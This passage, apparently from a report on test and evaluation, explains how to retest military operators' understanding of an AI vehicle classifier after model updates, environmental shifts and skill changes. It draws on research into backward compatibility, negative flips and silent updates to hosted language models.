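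Until a redesign is ready, the commander can restrict the system's use, but following the restriction may require the same understanding that people lack. If the classifier is banned in poor light, an operator who doesn't notice the light fading will keep using it. Software that hides the classifier's labels below a measured light level would enforce the ban, as long as the screen shows why the labels are gone.

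## Repeating the assessment after updates and experience

An assessment of operators' beliefs describes particular people, one version of the system and the conditions at the time. It can go out of date even if nobody forgets anything. The developers may release a new version, or the unit may move north for the winter. Operators also learn from experience, get out of practice and find uses for the software that nobody planned.

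### What each change looks like in the records

| Change | What the records tend to show |
|---|---|
| Developers update the software | Labels or error rates change abruptly on one date, for everyone who gets the update |
| The environment shifts | Errors rise at one site or in one season, while the version stays the same |
| Operators gain experience | Each person's pattern of checks changes over weeks, most of all for newcomers |
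| Operators lose skill | Second looks catch a smaller share of wrong labels, and people do worse with the software off |
| Operators invent new uses | The software runs at hours, in places or for tasks that no order mentions |

Abrupt changes after an update are easy to see in a chart. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers repeatedly questioned language models during the 2024 US election season and found "step" changes in the answers on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October step coincided with a new version of GPT-4o and appeared only in that model's answers. The researchers found no clear reason for the 24 September step, so such records can show that answers changed without showing why.

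Testers can narrow down the cause by running the same few hundred clips through the complete fielded system every week. If the labels on those clips change, somebody has changed the software. If they stay the same while errors in the field go up, the environment has probably changed. If neither the software nor the environment has changed but operators check less often, the operators themselves have changed.

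A drop in checking can be a good or bad sign. Suppose an operator checked 30% of labels in January and 12% in June (invented figures). If she still checks nearly everything at dusk but has stopped checking in daylight, she has learned when the errors occur. If she also checks less at dusk, she has probably become complacent.

People also learn about only some errors from experience. An operator who double-checks only the objects labelled "launcher" will learn which trucks the software mistakes for launchers. She won't learn about launchers labelled "truck", because she never checks objects with that label. After a year she may be much better at predicting the first kind of error, no better at predicting the second, and more confident about both.

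Skill loss makes a person's checks less reliable. Someone who reads labels all day gets little practice at recognising vehicles. If she used to catch every wrong label by looking again and now catches half, the error rate at which checking becomes worth her time doubles, from 5% to 10% in the earlier example. Testers can measure the loss by hiding the labels for twenty minutes every few months and asking her to name the vehicles.

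### How a better classifier can make a team worse

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied what happens when an AI improves after people have learned its weaknesses. They used the assembly-line game, in which workers accept or override an AI's answers, and raised its accuracy from 80% to 85% partway through. Team scores rose when the updated AI made errors in situations where workers had learned to override it, but dropped when it made errors in situations where they had learned to accept its answers, even though it was more accurate than before.

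The game's payoffs show how this can happen. A worker earns 4 cents for accepting a correct answer, loses 16 for accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing for overriding. Suppose red squares make up 20% of objects, and the AI is wrong on all of them and right on everything else. A worker who overrides it only on red squares earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. If an updated version is wrong on only 15% of objects, but none of them are red squares, the same strategy earns her 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents. If the remaining errors were all on red squares, she would still earn 3.2 cents without learning anything new.

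*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), a philosophical paper on updates, argues that people adapt and their teams' performance eventually returns to its earlier level. It also argues that recovery takes longer when users can't tell how the software's reasoning has changed, and that some will defer to a new version simply because it is the latest.

Backward compatibility measures how much of the old version's success the new one keeps:

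compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right.

Suppose testers run both versions of the vehicle classifier on the same 1,000 clips. The old version is right on 800 and the new one on 850, including 740 of those 800. Compatibility is 740/800, or 92.5%. The new version has 150 errors. Of these, 90 are errors the old version also made, and 60 are on clips it got right, which is where experience tells the operator to rely on the label. (These figures are invented.)

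Suppose an operator knows exactly which 200 clips the old version mislabels, checks only those, and catches every wrong label she checks. She misses no errors with the old version, but if she keeps checking the same clips after the update, she misses 60 errors and makes 110 unnecessary checks. Once she learns the new error pattern, she can catch every error with 150 checks. The update is therefore worth having, but it is dangerous until she learns that pattern.

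No one could have learned this from the accuracy figures alone. A new version that gets 850 clips right might include among them as few as 650 of the 800 that the old version got right, or all 800, so its compatibility could be anywhere from 81% to 100%.

### Turning sixty new errors into a briefing

Testers can deal with those 60 clips without repeating the whole assessment. They can first sort the clips by what an operator can see. In this invented case, 38 show canvas-covered trucks in daylight, now labelled "rocket launcher", 13 show tanks parked beside buildings, and 9 have nothing obvious in common.

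The next step is to check each pattern on new clips, since a pattern found by searching through 60 errors may be a coincidence. On 50 new clips of covered trucks, the old version gets 46 right and the new one gets 20. That pattern is real, and it affects whether the operator should check, because the new version's 60% error rate is far above the 5% at which checking is needed.

A retest of twelve clips can then cover the change. Four might show covered trucks that the new version gets wrong, and two might show covered trucks that it gets right. The other six might be two clips of tanks beside buildings, two with errors that the update fixed, and two ordinary successes. If operators take the retest before the briefing, testers will see how many still expect the old behaviour. A second set of twelve clips after the briefing shows whether it worked.

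The briefing should describe the difference between the versions, because operators already have a mental model of the old one. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) makes the same argument about explanations of AI in general. In its hypothetical example, the first version of a medical chatbot recommends urgent help in 85% of the cases that need it, the second in 90% and the third in 20%. Users given only a description of the third version would have to discover the drop themselves. For the classifier, four sentences might be enough: "The new version often labels covered trucks 'rocket launcher' in daylight. The old one rarely did. Check any launcher label on a covered vehicle. Keep checking at dusk, where the new version is better but still makes too many mistakes."

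The commander instead needs to know how many more false launcher labels to expect. If 30 covered trucks drive through the port each day and the system labels 60% of them as launchers, he should expect 18 more false labels a day, on top of the 20 or so he had already accepted.

### Language models that change under the same name

Updates to language models often introduce new errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied updates to openly available models and used the term negative flips for errors on questions the old version had answered correctly. The negative flip rate is one minus backward compatibility, so it would be 7.5% for the classifier. In one example, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey. The old model's uncertainty helped predict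 the flips but didn't fully explain them, especially on harder tasks. Testers who check only the cases where the old version was unsure will therefore miss some flips.

The same happens with more recent models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested language models on judging whether documents were relevant to a search. Under one set of instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1 but misjudged 5.7% of the cases the older version had judged correctly. The direction of a change is also hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading by language models, found that grading severity changed in all five version changes it examined, with no consistent direction even within one model family.

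An operator knows when a new version of the classifier arrives, but users of a hosted language model may not know when it has changed, because the supplier can change the model, its hidden instructions or the filters around it without changing the name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer such models. All nine had dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the published safety evaluation.

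Several studies have caught changes of this kind:

- *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes daily tests of chatbots. On several days Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training knowledge, and its judgments changed on exactly those days.
- Kirgis and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.
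- In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Grok 4's website gave scores between 10 and 92 to the same prompt about a pseudo-scientific claim. Two weeks later it gave 70 to 75. The average score through the programming interface was 24.8 both times.

The Grok result shows the risk of automating checks through a programming interface when operators use a website, because testers who did so would have recorded no change.

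Test results can differ between two dates even without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. Testers should therefore run the old version twice to see how many "new errors" appear without an update. A fault in the test can also look like an update. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), an effect that was strong in May had disappeared in June, although the researchers requested the same dated version of GPT-4o. They checked their procedure and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. They may be right, but the measurement was exactly zero in all eight runs, which is odd enough that a broken connection somewhere is worth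 ruling out.

Users notice some changes after an update. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) linked negative reviews of a chatbot app to its versions and found that users often compared the new version with an earlier one when complaining, for example about its memory or the quality of conversation. These complaints come only from people annoyed enough to write a review, so they don't show how many others noticed nothing. Users also seem to start exploring again when they know that a model is new. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that 246 people had settled into fixed habits with GPT-3.5, but began to vary their wording about as much as a typical beginner when they moved to GPT-4.

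An operator who gets an unannounced update has no such reason to explore. Users often keep trusting a system even after an update makes it worse, according to research by Zhang and colleagues cited in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025). The same paper cites evidence that merely telling people about an update can help repair trust after a failure. That is a reason to announce every update, though a notice that gives only the version number doesn't help users work out what to check.

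### US guidance on assessment after fielding

US guidance supports repeated testing but is much more specific about the system than about its users. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing requires the test strategy to include a plan for monitoring the system and detecting changes in its design or environment that may require more tests. The strategy must also list the measures that testers will need to re-evaluate because of new sensors, new data or a changing threat. Testers must automate as much as possible, detect shifts in the incoming data promptly, and support reverting to an earlier version if the new one causes problems.

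The manual lists the user's ability to predict what the system will do as one factor in judging its effectiveness and suitability. A program office could therefore include that ability in its re-evaluations, and should, but the manual doesn't explicitly require it. The manual also excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover the systems most likely to change without notice.

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems has a section on "post-acceptance testing", which the department expects future systems to need because complete testing before fielding is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. The department recommends continuous monitoring through logs and user feedback, regular trials in realistic scenarios, and "red teams" who try to make the fielded system fail. One purpose is to assess operators' workload and interactions with the system and to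 improve their training. The department notes that this testing takes people and money and may disrupt operations. The guidebook also lists "increased user confidence" as a benefit, but confidence is only a benefit if it is justified. Operators who watch a demonstration with twenty successes could easily end up with a worse mental model than before.

### A schedule for retesting

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for disclosing or re-evaluating a change: a change in what the system can do, a drift in its behaviour, and a change to one of its components. These triggers work for software, but an assessment of people's beliefs also needs triggers that concern the people.

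| Trigger | Whom to retest | What to automate | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Operators who rely on labels that got worse, and the commander if his limits may change | Running both versions on the answer key and listing new errors | Sorting the errors, writing the briefing, asking for predictions |
| Change to the screen, a threshold or a connected system | Everyone who reads or acts on the output | Replaying clips through the complete system | Asking what each output now means |
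| New region, season or sensor | The commander, testers and operators concerned | Comparing incoming video with the clips in the key | Filming and labelling new clips |
| Six months without a test, or a return from long leave | A rotating sample of operators, and everyone returning | Choosing clips and scoring answers | Interviewing people about their wrong answers |
| An accident, a surprise or an unplanned use | The people involved, then others in the same job | Searching the log for similar cases | Asking what they expected |

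Six months is a judgement, and a unit whose records show a decline sooner should test sooner.

Some automated tools can detect changes in a hosted language model without a task-specific test. *You've Changed* (2025) describes one that compares fairly generic generated text and gives the probability that the model has changed. It can't determine whether the change affects a particular task, so it is better for deciding when to run the answer key than for replacing it.

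Logs won't show a belief that hasn't yet affected anything. To find such beliefs, testers need to watch people use the system freely during exercises. They can set a mission without a script and write down every use that isn't on the original list of decisions. Suppose an operator waits whenever a label flickers between "truck" and "rocket launcher" because she has worked out that flickering means the scores are close. Nobody taught her this, and it is a sensible way to recover information that the screen hides. Then the developers release an update that steadies the display by showing the most common label over the past two seconds. The model hasn't changed, and the displayed labels are at least as accurate when checked against the answer key, but she now takes a steady label as a sign that the software is sure. A tester who had asked her why she was waiting could have warned the developers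 before the update.

Exercises can also reveal uses beyond the classifier's purpose. An operator might treat an hour without launcher labels as proof that a road is clear, although nobody has measured how many launchers the software misses there. The evaluator can then add that decision to her list and find out what she must be able to predict, or the commander can forbid that use.

### When updates come faster than tests

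The obvious objection is that nobody can retest people after every software change. The Department of Defense warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from tests, but its leaders also want faster updates. A January 2026 strategy memo called for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, as a "primary procurement criterion". Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts this with the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available in its cloud for top secret work.

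A retest can be short. If twelve clips and a briefing take 15 minutes, forty operators need ten hours in total. Monthly retests would take 120 hours a year, compared with 960 for a two-hour session each time. Many updates won't need a retest, because the answer key will show no new errors in conditions where people rely on the label. But someone still has to sort the errors and write the briefing, and a project that updates its model every week will soon run out of people to do this.

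The simplest remedy is to release updates less often. The developers can keep improving the model but send it to operators only every three months. They can still send security fixes in between, as long as the fixes don't change the labels on the answer key. For a hosted language model, the buyer can ask for a fixed, dated version. Abraham and Bucknall found that five of the nine companies documented a way to request one, though the buyer has to trust the company about which version is running.

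A compatibility limit lets updates through as long as they break little. A contract might require each new version to keep 98% of the old version's successes and all of those in a short list of critical cases. Developers can train for this. Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for new errors, so that the software minimises

*L* + *λD*,

where *L* is the usual measure of error over all the training examples, *D* is the same measure over only those that the old version got right, and *λ* sets how much new errors matter. Ordinary training did not produce compatible updates in the three high-stakes tasks they examined. A larger *λ* makes the update more compatible, usually at some cost in accuracy.

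The lower accuracy may be worth accepting. Suppose this method gives a classifier that is right on 835 clips, including 792 of the old 800. It makes 15 more errors than the version that is right on 850, but an operator with the old habits would miss only 8 errors instead of 60. If nobody checks labels, the more accurate version is better.

The limit has to apply to losses since the version people last learned, because small losses add up. If each of twelve monthly updates keeps 97% of the remaining original successes, and none restores earlier losses, every update would pass a 97% limit, but only 69% of the original successes would be left after a year (0.97¹² ≈ 0.69).

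*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes tailoring each update to the user's experience. This can improve the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy, though the gains varied widely between users. The approach seems a poor fit for a military unit, because two operators who share a screen in shifts would have different classifiers and could not warn each other about mistakes to expect.

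Going back to the old version, or using it only for risky cases, also has drawbacks. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old model's correct judgments, but going back lost 21.8% of the new model's. In the classifier example, going back would lose 110 of the new version's 850 successes, or 13%. Operators who had just learned the new version would have to relearn the old one. Sheng and Lu tried using the old model only for the cases most at risk of a negative flip. They present this as a proof of concept, and no single warning sign worked best for all tasks and updates. With this approach, operators would also have to predict a mixture of two versions without necessarily knowing which one had produced the label.

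The remaining option is to restrict what people may do with the system until someone has retested them. The commander could permit the new classifier immediately in open country, where the key shows no new errors, and require a second person to confirm launcher labels on covered vehicles everywhere else. A language model that changes every few weeks may have to be limited to uses where nobody depends on predicting it. For example, a commander can skip the retest when the agent that drafts his daily summary is updated, as long as ordinary software still inserts the vehicle counts and a person still has to send every message.
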